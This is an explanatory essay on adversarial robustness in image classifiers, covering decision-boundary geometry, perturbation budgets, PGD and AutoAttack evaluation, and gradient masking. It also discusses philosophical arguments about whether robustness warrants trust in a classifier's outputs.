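# Robust decision boundaries in image classifiers and whether they justify trust in the outputs

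## Decision boundaries and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled example images rather than following hand-written rules. Researchers call a classifier robust when small, deliberately chosen changes to an image do not change its label. Networks trained in the ordinary way usually are not robust, and an attacker can change the label by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers first studied robustness as a security problem, but many people now also treat it as a sign that a classifier deserves trust. Robustness is mostly a geometric property, and whether it justifies trust depends on what that property consists of.

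### From pixels to one answer

Much of this research uses two public collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and 10,000 of the images are set aside for testing. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its usual version has 1,000 classes.

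The network receives a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the image corresponds to a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which does a fairly simple calculation on the output of earlier ones. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

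Suppose the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier answers "cat" because that class has the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 67%. A calibrated classifier would be right on 67% of the answers it gives with 67% confidence, but the softmax formula does not ensure this.

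Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence in "cat" to 87% but doesn't change the order of the classes. Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number never changes its answer on any image, though it can change the confidence.

A classifier assigns a label to every possible image, which divides the space of images into regions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), defines the decision boundary as the set of points where regions with different labels meet. At these points, two classes tie for the highest logit. For example, an image whose cat and dog logits tie for highest is on the boundary, and a tiny change to the image is enough to decide its label. Doubling all the logits preserves these ties, so the boundary doesn't move.

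### How far away the boundary is

The distance from an image to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that gives the image a different label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, call this distance the robustness of the classifier at that image. Size can be measured with different norms. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, regardless of how many others change.

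A toy classifier with two inputs and two classes shows the difference. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, with weights w = (3, 4) and b = −5. It assigns one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the boundary is the line where the score is zero. The point x = (3, 1) has a score of 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8.

In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest path from the point to the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. Its length is the score divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights, or 8/√(9 + 16) = 1.6. Adding (−0.96, −1.28) to the point moves it to (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero.

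In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any coordinate, so the most efficient attack lowers both coordinates by the same amount t. The score then falls by 3t + 4t = 7t and reaches zero at t = 8/7, or about 1.14. The divisor is now 7, the sum of the absolute weights. From the same point, an attacker with an allowance of 1.5 can cross the line if the allowance is measured in ℓ∞, but not if it is measured in ℓ2. A claim that an image is "far from the boundary" therefore needs to specify the norm.

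A high score also doesn't mean that a point is far from the decision boundary. Doubling w and b raises the score at (3, 1) from 8 to 16, but the ℓ2 distance stays at 1.6 because the norm of w, which divides the score, doubles too.

With more than two classes, the predicted class has a boundary with each other class. For a linear classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculate an image's distance to each boundary by dividing the difference between the two classes' scores by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these is the image's distance to the decision boundary. The nearest boundary may not be with the class that has the second-highest score, because a class with a much lower score can be closer if its score rises quickly as the image changes. Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula, so researchers approximate the distance, for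 instance by treating the network as linear near the image and repeating the calculation in steps.

### The discovery of adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to change the classifier's answer. Two groups described such perturbations in 2013. One of them, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, worked in security, and posted their 2013 paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, online in 2017. They asked how the maker of a malicious PDF file could alter it until a detector let it through, and their method searched for the version with the lowest "malicious" score within a maximum distance of the original. They noted that an attacker should move the file well past the decision boundary, where the detector gives the wrong answer with high confidence, because a defender could catch a file just across the boundary by adjusting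 the threshold slightly. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library for such attacks, includes an image example adapted from this work, in which small steps change a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labels it a 7.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied deep networks, which had recently become the best image classifiers available. For every image they tried, they found a hardly visible perturbation that made the network label it wrongly. They had expected a good network to ignore such small changes, because they do not turn one object into another. The same altered images often fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

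They compared perturbations chosen to cause errors with random noise on images of handwritten digits, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The chosen perturbations reduced accuracy to 0% with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe this geometrically, saying that the boundary is far from a typical image in a random direction but very near in a few particular directions.

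*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this using only a linear score and many inputs. Suppose each of 3,072 inputs changes by 0.01, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, and if the weights have an average magnitude of m, the total rise is 0.01 × 3,072 × m, or about 31m. If the same 0.01 changes are made in random directions, they mostly cancel. With weights of similar magnitude, the typical shift is then about 0.55m, less than a fiftieth as much. The toy classifier above had only two inputs, so it hardly showed this effect.

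Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to small perturbations in the same way linear models are. They supported this with an attack that takes one step computed from a linear approximation. A network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images mislabeled 87% of the altered images and assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues later refined this account, describing networks as roughly linear around most images but sharply curved in a small number of directions, where attacks tend to succeed.

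### Threat models and budgets

An attacker with enough freedom to alter an image can change a classifier's answer, for example by replacing a cat with a dog, so a claim of robustness has to state what the attacker may do. Biggio and colleagues distinguished the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and ability to alter the input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, assumes an attacker who knows the network completely, and defines the threat model as the set of perturbations the attacker may use. That set usually contains every change up to a maximum size in a given norm. This maximum is called the perturbation budget and written ε.

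The common budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, both in the ℓ∞ norm. Each colour value of a pixel is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each colour value by up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, raising or lowering each one independently.

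RobustBench also uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. This budget and the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 each allow changes that the other forbids, so a classifier that withstands attacks within one need not withstand attacks within the other. Moving every colour value by the full 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget, however, allows an attacker to move a single colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

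Croce and colleagues adopted perturbation budgets from the literature that are small enough to leave the true label unchanged, so a changed answer can be called a mistake. The small budgets also keep the threat model narrow. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a person, but it changes colour values along every sharp edge by far more than the eight steps the budget allows. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

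Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Those perturbations include leaving the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Nobody can check every perturbation for a large network, so published robust accuracy figures usually give the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack.

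*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the set has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. Out of 10,000 test images, it classifies 9,360 correctly, and the attack turns 1,832 of those into errors. The best model without robust training has 99.5% clean accuracy.

### Three things called robustness

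"Robustness" has other meanings, and researchers do not always specify which they mean. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, complained that the word had become interchangeable with "adversarial robustness", and built a test of robustness to common image corruptions. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including blur, noise, fog and heavy file compression, each at five levels of severity. These corruptions are often easy to see and are not tailored to the classifier. The test averages results over the kinds of corruption, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst change the attacker can find for each image. A classifier can therefore do well on average and still have a decision boundary very close to an image, in a direction that random corruption almost never takes.

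A classifier can also be tested on unaltered images from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this change in source natural distribution shift. One of their test sets, ImageNetV2, is a collection of new photographs meant to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. This kind of shift has no perturbation budget, because nobody can describe the difference between two sets of photographs as a list of permitted pixel changes. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to new sources of images.

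In what follows, "robust" without further qualification means robust to worst-case perturbations within a stated budget.

Official definitions of robustness are much broader. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, quote a draft international standard that defines it as the degree to which an AI system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". They conclude from the standards and the research literature that robustness is an attribute of trustworthiness. Hardly anyone would dispute that if a classifier performed well under any circumstances, but the property that researchers train for and measure concerns only small changes around a given image. Robust accuracy counts only correct answers, because every test image comes with its true label. Someone who uses the classifier on a new photograph has no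 such label, so she can learn from its robustness at most that the answer would have been the same had the pixels been slightly different. This leaves open whether that stability is a reason to believe the answer.

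## What it takes to trust a classifier's output

A physician who accepts a classifier's diagnosis without examining the X-ray herself is trusting its output. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review, explains reliance on medical AI with a similar case where a physician delegates the task of making an accurate prediction. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, defines trusting an algorithm as treating the evidence it provides as sufficient for belief. A physician's belief often leads directly to treatment, so trust here means treating an output as sufficient for belief or action. If she takes the diagnosis as one clue among several, she doesn't trust it in this sense, and a much worse classifier could still be useful to her.

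### Trust and warranted trust

People can trust a classifier for bad reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) separates trust, which is an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy only with respect to a "contract", a particular behaviour that the user expects of it, such as giving correct labels. The user's trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it.

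A user may trust a model because its interface is polished. A large budget tends to produce both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together. But a user won over by the interface would trust the model just as much if the model were made worse. Researchers could test for this by measuring people's trust, damaging or improving the model, and measuring their trust again. If their trust doesn't respond to the change, it is unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good and never fails.

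The same test applies to robustness. Suppose a hospital trusts a classifier because attacks rarely change its answers. Robustness is the property that matters if the contract is that nobody can alter a diagnosis by tampering slightly with the pixels. But suppose the contract is that the diagnoses are correct. A second version of the classifier could give answers that are just as hard to change but more often wrong. If the hospital would trust both versions equally, its trust in the diagnoses is not warranted.

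Official frameworks also list robustness as one property among several. The European Commission's expert guidelines, from which Jacovi and Miller draw examples of contracts, list it with privacy, transparency, fairness and other properties. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise covers many properties, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together.

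### Reliabilism

How good must a classifier be to warrant trust in its correctness? One answer comes from reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could check. They argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable. They borrow Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine, in which a good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. This view has an obvious appeal for neural networks, which are about as hard to inspect as simulations, because the user needs a track record but doesn't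 have to examine the inner workings.

Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman did, because they want researchers to have reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. These reasons can come from checking the program and comparing its results with measurements, from its history of successes and failures, from expert judgement, or from robustness analysis. In their field, robustness analysis means building several different models and seeing whether they agree. It does not involve adversarial perturbations.

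For a classifier, reliability is close to accuracy. Vandenburgh points out that if a classifier is right on 90% of the images in some setting, a belief based on its output there has a 90% chance of being true. The setting matters because models with impressive accuracy in training often fail in use. Grote, Genin and Sullivan start from this problem in *Reliability in Machine Learning*.

A classifier can also get most answers right just because of how common each class is. Vandenburgh gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A classifier that always answers "healthy" correctly classifies 980 of every 1,000 patients and misses all 20 who are ill. It is also perfectly robust, because it has no decision boundary and no perturbation can change its output, so its robust accuracy is 98%. A reliabilist can object that the relevant figure here is accuracy on ill patients, which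 is zero. But then she has to say which group of cases reliability should be measured on, and neither overall accuracy nor robustness determines that.

### Knowledge and the safety condition

Vandenburgh proposes a stricter standard, on which an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He imagines a hospital that trains a classifier to detect Covid from chest X-rays, an example based on work by DeGrave and colleagues (2021). The hospital takes its Covid-negative images from one public collection and its Covid-positive images from another. The collections also differ in ways unrelated to Covid, such as the amount of space above the patients' shoulders, and the classifier learns to use these differences. It may do reasonably well in practice, but its diagnosis depends partly on how the patient was standing.

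Vandenburgh explains what is wrong with this using a standard example from the theory of knowledge. A clock has stopped at 8:14, and someone happens to look at it at 8:14. Her belief about the time is true, and justified because clocks are usually reliable. But she doesn't know the time, because if she had looked a minute later, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

The safety condition captures what she lacks. It requires that a belief could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in every nearby possible situation in which the person still holds it. For a classifier, the relevant situations are the nearby ones in which it gives the same answer. The Covid classifier can fail this condition even when its diagnosis is correct, because a healthy patient might have stood in the same position and the classifier might still have answered "Covid".

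The safety condition is nearly the reverse of a robustness test. In a robustness test, we vary the pixels without changing the true class and check whether the answer changes. To apply the safety condition, we keep the answer fixed and check whether it becomes false as the situation varies. A stopped clock's reading never changes, so nobody can learn the time from it, and the classifier that always answers "healthy" has the same defect.

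Vandenburgh argues that people need knowledge, not just reliability, before they can stop inquiring and act. He compares relying on accuracy to holding a bus company liable for a crash only because it runs 80% of the city's buses. The company probably caused the crash, but a court shouldn't find it liable on that evidence alone. The comparison doesn't settle the matter for medicine, where physicians routinely act on test results that are only probably right. It is more persuasive when a patient asks why she in particular received a diagnosis.

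Safety also depends on the surroundings. In a case that Goldman made famous, a driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. His eyesight is fine and he correctly believes that it is a barn, but he doesn't know it, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. Vandenburgh describes a Covid classifier that mistakes SARS, another respiratory disease, for Covid. Its diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS.

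Vandenburgh gives two reasons why the nearby situations are not simply the images within the perturbation budget. First, the budget leaves out many situations that could easily have happened. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, the situation would have been almost the same, but the pixels would no longer line up and the distance between the two images could be very large. Second, the budget includes situations that almost certainly would not have happened. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an ill patient's, the distance between the two patients' images would be zero, even though a great deal about the world would have to be different for this to happen.

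### Whether trust requires adversarial robustness

Vandenburgh concludes that knowledge does not in general require adversarial robustness. People's own judgement isn't robust in this sense. A liar can deceive a listener, and a prankster could paint mules to look like zebras, but people still learn from testimony and still know a zebra when they see one at the zoo. Such deceptions only matter where they are likely, so whether a classifier needs to be robust depends on how likely attacks are where people use it. A hospital that controls its scanners and records can keep attackers out and may not need a robust classifier.

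Where attacks are common, they undermine trust in untouched images too, just as the fake barns undermine the driver's belief about the real one. Vandenburgh also allows that adversarial robustness may be necessary for inputs that nobody can secure and that sophisticated attackers want to manipulate. His examples come from social media, where people have reason to evade facial recognition and the operators of automated accounts have reason to evade detection.

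The best reply to Vandenburgh concerns the reasons behind a classifier's answers, and it applies even where nobody will ever attack. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes the leading explanation of adversarial vulnerability, which it attributes to the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) among others. The explanation is that networks learn to use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that people can't make out and that have no causal connection to the class. Attackers exploit these patterns. If so, a successful attack in a laboratory is evidence that the classifier's ordinary answers also depend on them. Vandenburgh can't easily dismiss this, because he holds that knowledge requires the right answer for the right reason, and he accepts tests on artificial images that may never occur in practice, such as healthy lungs combined with the background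 of a Covid patient's X-ray.

The reply doesn't quite show that robustness is necessary, because a classifier can depend on an irrelevant feature without ever being wrong. Vandenburgh gives an example where x and y are each 0 or 1 and the task is to report x. The classifier calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 1, changing y from 0 to 1 raises z from 1 to 1.3, but the answer is correct in all four cases. If the formula were z = x + 0.6y, the classifier would wrongly answer 1 when x was 0 and y was 1, because z would be 0.6. Some of the patterns that people can't see may also be good evidence of the class, though Freiesleben and Grote call it tremendously hard to separate these from the rest. Vulnerability to attack is therefore a reason for suspicion, but other evidence about the classifier might remove that suspicion.

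A classifier's answer can hold up under attack and still rest on the wrong features. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that correctly labelled an Amazon review as negative, with high confidence. A method for estimating which words mattered most picked out "back", "the", "anything" and "through", none of which has anything to do with a bad review. Neither software that searches for adversarial changes nor replacing words by hand with synonyms changed the label, but deleting some of the irrelevant words changed it to positive. This is one example, about text, and it covers only the attacks the researchers tried.

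There is also a limit to how much robustness we can demand. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers the requirement that whenever a classifier gives a particular answer, it must give the same answer on every realistic image within a fixed distance ε. Suppose a photograph of a cat can be changed into one of a dog in steps smaller than ε, with every image along the way realistic. If the classifier answers "cat" on the first image, it must answer "cat" on the second. The requirement applies to that answer too, so the classifier must answer "cat" on the third, and so on until it calls the dog a cat. If such paths connect all realistic images, the classifier must answer "cat" on all of them or on none.

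If realistic images form a connected space, a useful classifier can't be robust at a fixed distance around every one of them. The most a user can hope for is that it is robust around her own image. Hornischer considers letting the distance vary from image to image, but this condition is too weak. Typical networks satisfy it automatically, because even an image near the boundary has some tiny region around it where the answer stays the same. A third version requires only that the answer is probably the same on similar images, and Hornischer regards this as promising but unsettled.

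### The argument from robustness to trust

Getting from robustness to warranted trust in a particular output takes five premises:

1. The answer does not change under the allowed perturbations.
2. The tests show this for the output in hand.
3. An answer that does not change is more likely to be correct.
4. The confidence matches how often such answers are correct.
5. Images met in use resemble those tested.

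The conclusion is that the user is warranted in treating the output as sufficient for belief or action if the confidence is high enough for her purpose. A reliabilist could accept this, but Vandenburgh would still want to know why the output is likely to be correct. All five premises could be true of a classifier that detects Covid from the space above a patient's shoulders, as long as the hospital kept positioning its Covid patients differently from the others.

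Premise 1 requires the decision boundary to lie further from the image than the perturbation budget, measured in the threat model's norm. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness more generally, as the stability of a target when something else, the modifier, changes within a stated range, with a tolerance for how much the target may vary. Premise 1 covers only a narrow case, in which the target is the predicted class, the modifier is the pixel values, the range is the threat model and the tolerance is zero. A user who cares about accuracy in a new clinic has a different target and modifier, so she needs separate evidence.

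Premise 2 is difficult because robust accuracy describes a whole test set, whereas the user has one image. In Bunzel's comparison, even the most robust CIFAR-10 model from RobustBench keeps only about 80% of its correct answers under attack. To check whether the answer for her own image is robust, the user would have to attack that image. A failed attack would not show that a better one would also fail, but a mathematical proof covering that image would.

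Premise 3 connects stability with truth, and robust accuracy alone can't support it because robust accuracy leaves out stable wrong answers. Out of 10,000 test images, the same RobustBench model gives 7,528 correct answers that survive the attack, 1,832 correct answers that don't, and 640 wrong ones. Suppose 200 of these errors are stable. The model's stable answers would then be right 97% of the time and its unstable ones 81%. If 600 of the errors were stable, its stable answers would be right 93% of the time and its unstable ones 98%. Premise 3 is true of this model only if fewer than about 515 of the 640 errors are stable, that is, if its errors are stable less often than its correct answers.

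Premise 4 matters because an answer that is "more likely to be correct" may still not be likely enough to act on. Jacovi and Miller imagine a classifier with two possible answers that is right only half the time. A user could still trust some of its answers if she could tell which were likely to be right, and calibrated confidence would give her a way to tell. Robustness doesn't guarantee calibration, because doubling a network's logits raises its confidence without moving the decision boundary. The original and the doubled version are equally accurate and equally robust, so they can't both be calibrated.

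Premise 5 is needed because every test uses images that someone has already collected. For trust based on test results, Jacovi and Miller require that the test images represent the ones the user will rely on the classifier for, and that conditions haven't changed much since the test. Freiesleben and Grote mention a system for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during its development. In a field study in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. A change in lighting can easily change pixel values by more than the eight steps that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows, so robustness within that budget wouldn't guarantee robustness to the lighting. In the SARS example, the diagnoses become unsafe because the hospital has a different mix of patients, even if no individual image looks unusual. To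 support premise 5, the user needs results from the place where she will use the classifier, such as its accuracy on correctly labelled images from her own clinic.

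## Measuring robustness with attacks

Researchers usually test whether a classifier's answer can change within a perturbation budget by trying to change it. An attack on one image either succeeds or fails, and they turn many such results into a measure of robustness in two ways.

### Minimum perturbation and robust accuracy

One measure is the minimum perturbation, an image's distance to the decision boundary. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, most methods for assessing adversarial robustness aim to find it. The other measure is robust accuracy, for which researchers fix a perturbation budget in advance and the attack only has to cause an error within it.

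Suppose a classifier labels five test images correctly, and their minimum perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm are 2, 6, 9, 10 and 30 steps of 1/255. At a budget of 8/255, an attack can change two of the five labels, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 4/255 it is 80%, and at 16/255 it is 20%. The average minimum perturbation is 11.4 steps, which is above 8 even though two images fail at that budget. If the most robust image moved from 30 steps to 60, the average would rise to 17.4, but robust accuracy would stay the same at all three budgets. A few very robust images can therefore make the average look good, and a robust accuracy figure applies to only one budget.

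The two measures also differ in what counts as a successful attack. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) distinguishes perturbations that change the prediction from those that make it wrong. The minimum perturbation is usually the smallest one that changes the prediction, whereas robust accuracy depends on whether the prediction is wrong. Identifying a wrong prediction, unlike a changed one, requires a true label. Strictly, this should be the label of the altered image, but nobody has labelled the altered images, so researchers keep the original label and assume the budget is too small to change the true class.

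### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks use the network's gradient. During training, the gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how a small change to each colour value in the image would affect the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Raising the loss therefore lowers p. For example, the loss is 0.40 when p is 67% and 2.41 when p is 9%.

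Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget and repeats two operations. It takes a step that raises the loss, and it then moves the result back inside the budget if the step went too far. This second operation is the projection. In the ℓ∞ norm, the update is

x₍ₖ₊₁₎ = P( x₍ₖ₎ + η · sign(∇L(x₍ₖ₎)) ),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the image, η the step size and P the projection. Taking the sign means that every colour value moves by the same amount, up or down. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 can go no higher than 128. If the attack raises it by three each time, it goes to 123, then 126, then 129, and the projection brings it back to 128.

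The attack succeeds on the toy classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. At the point (3, 1) the score is 8, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5. Each step lowers both coordinates by 0.5 and the score by 3.5, so three steps take the score to 4.5, 1 and then −2.5, which is on the other side of the boundary. A single step of 1.5 would have had the same result, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. The gradient of a deep network varies with the input, so an attack that recalculates it after every step can find perturbations that a single step misses.

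PGD takes little compute and often works well, but the researcher has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few steps, so an attack with 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than a much shorter one. Poor choices make the classifier look more robust than it is, and researchers testing their own defence have little incentive to look for better ones.

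### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with settings that stay the same for every classifier:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD begins with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.
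- Auto-PGD with the "difference of logits ratio" loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary with each of nine wrong classes. It succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's output scores but not its gradients.

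The difference of logits ratio, in its basic form, divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the ratio is 1/2. Doubling the logits doesn't change the ratio, so a network can't weaken an attack that uses this ratio just by being extremely confident.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, and an answer counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Using several attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 model that had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the other loss. On another model, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

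Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. For all but one model, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. They did not adapt the attacks to any of the defences. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible one.

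RobustBench adopted AutoAttack because a leaderboard needs a test that is the same for every entry and doesn't depend on the skill of the person running it. The leaderboard's maintainers run the attack themselves. They exclude classifiers that have mostly zero gradients, give random outputs, or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because the standard attacks are unreliable on them. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard shows the lower robust accuracy in a separate column.

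*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tries to improve on AutoAttack with a program that assembles its own combination of attacks from components that include AutoAttack's. AutoAttack is still the common choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which uses it on 1,024 validation images, attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

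### Why the score is an upper bound

A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can check. If the alteration is within the allowed budget, the image proves that the classifier's answer is not robust. A failed attack doesn't prove that the answer is robust, because the attack may have missed such an image. Some fragile answers may therefore be counted as robust, so the measured robust accuracy is at least as high as the true one.

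Better attacks can lower the measured robust accuracy, but researchers usually can't tell how far it remains above the true value. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy under a norm budget is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Certificates, which are mathematical proofs that an answer cannot change, give a lower bound on the true value.

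The two bounds are occasionally close. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to be easy to certify. Certificates covered 93.32% of the test images and AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so only 0.64% of the images remain undecided. The paper that introduced the classifier had reported 96.38%, based on weaker attacks.

The gap can also be very large. The classifier on which FAB failed had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did much better on this model than the attacks that do. This was suspicious because the extra information from gradients should make an attack stronger. When they restarted Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack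 lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished.

### Defences that hid their gradients

A defence can stop gradient attacks without moving the decision boundary. If the gradient at an image doesn't point towards nearby adversarial images, an attack that follows it will miss them. Researchers call this gradient masking. *REGroup* (2020) distinguishes gradients that become very small, gradients that disappear and gradients that random noise makes unreliable. A defence that rounds every colour value to one of a few levels removes the gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value, and so the network's output, unchanged.

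According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of the nine papers on adversarial defence at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on this gradient masking. Attackers learned to get around it by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient, averaging the gradient over many runs if the network is random, or using an attack that needs no gradients. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it is designed for a particular defence.

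Masking can also happen by accident. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a surprisingly strong case in fully differentiable networks, which had no rounding or image compression to break the gradients.

One simple way to check an attack is to give it an unlimited budget. Robust accuracy should then be 0%, because the attack could replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for paper ballots, reports that a network still had 16% robust accuracy when an iterative gradient attack could set every pixel to any value. The attack must have been failing, so its results at smaller budgets were little evidence of the network's robustness.

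Convincing evidence of robustness can still mislead, as it did for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. After some normalisation, CrossMax gives each class its third-highest score from any layer, so one or two fooled layers can't determine the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training on adversarial images. They also showed that an attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced an image with the features of a cat. This suggested that the gradients were informative and that the network used features people recognise.

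Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and measured 88.9% accuracy on clean images and 61.8% under AutoAttack. To test the attack itself, they then altered the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial image nearby. The original attack found one in only 60% of cases.

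They next built a stronger attack from known techniques. Ordinary PGD with 500 steps reduced robust accuracy to 54.0%. The largest single improvement came from attacking a version of the network that averaged the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, then using the resulting images on the real defence. This reduced robust accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the defence's random noise brought it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss brought it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the same sequence reduced robust accuracy from 47.9% to 13.8%. These results come from 100 test images per dataset, so they could be off by several points, but sampling error can't explain a fall of fifty points.

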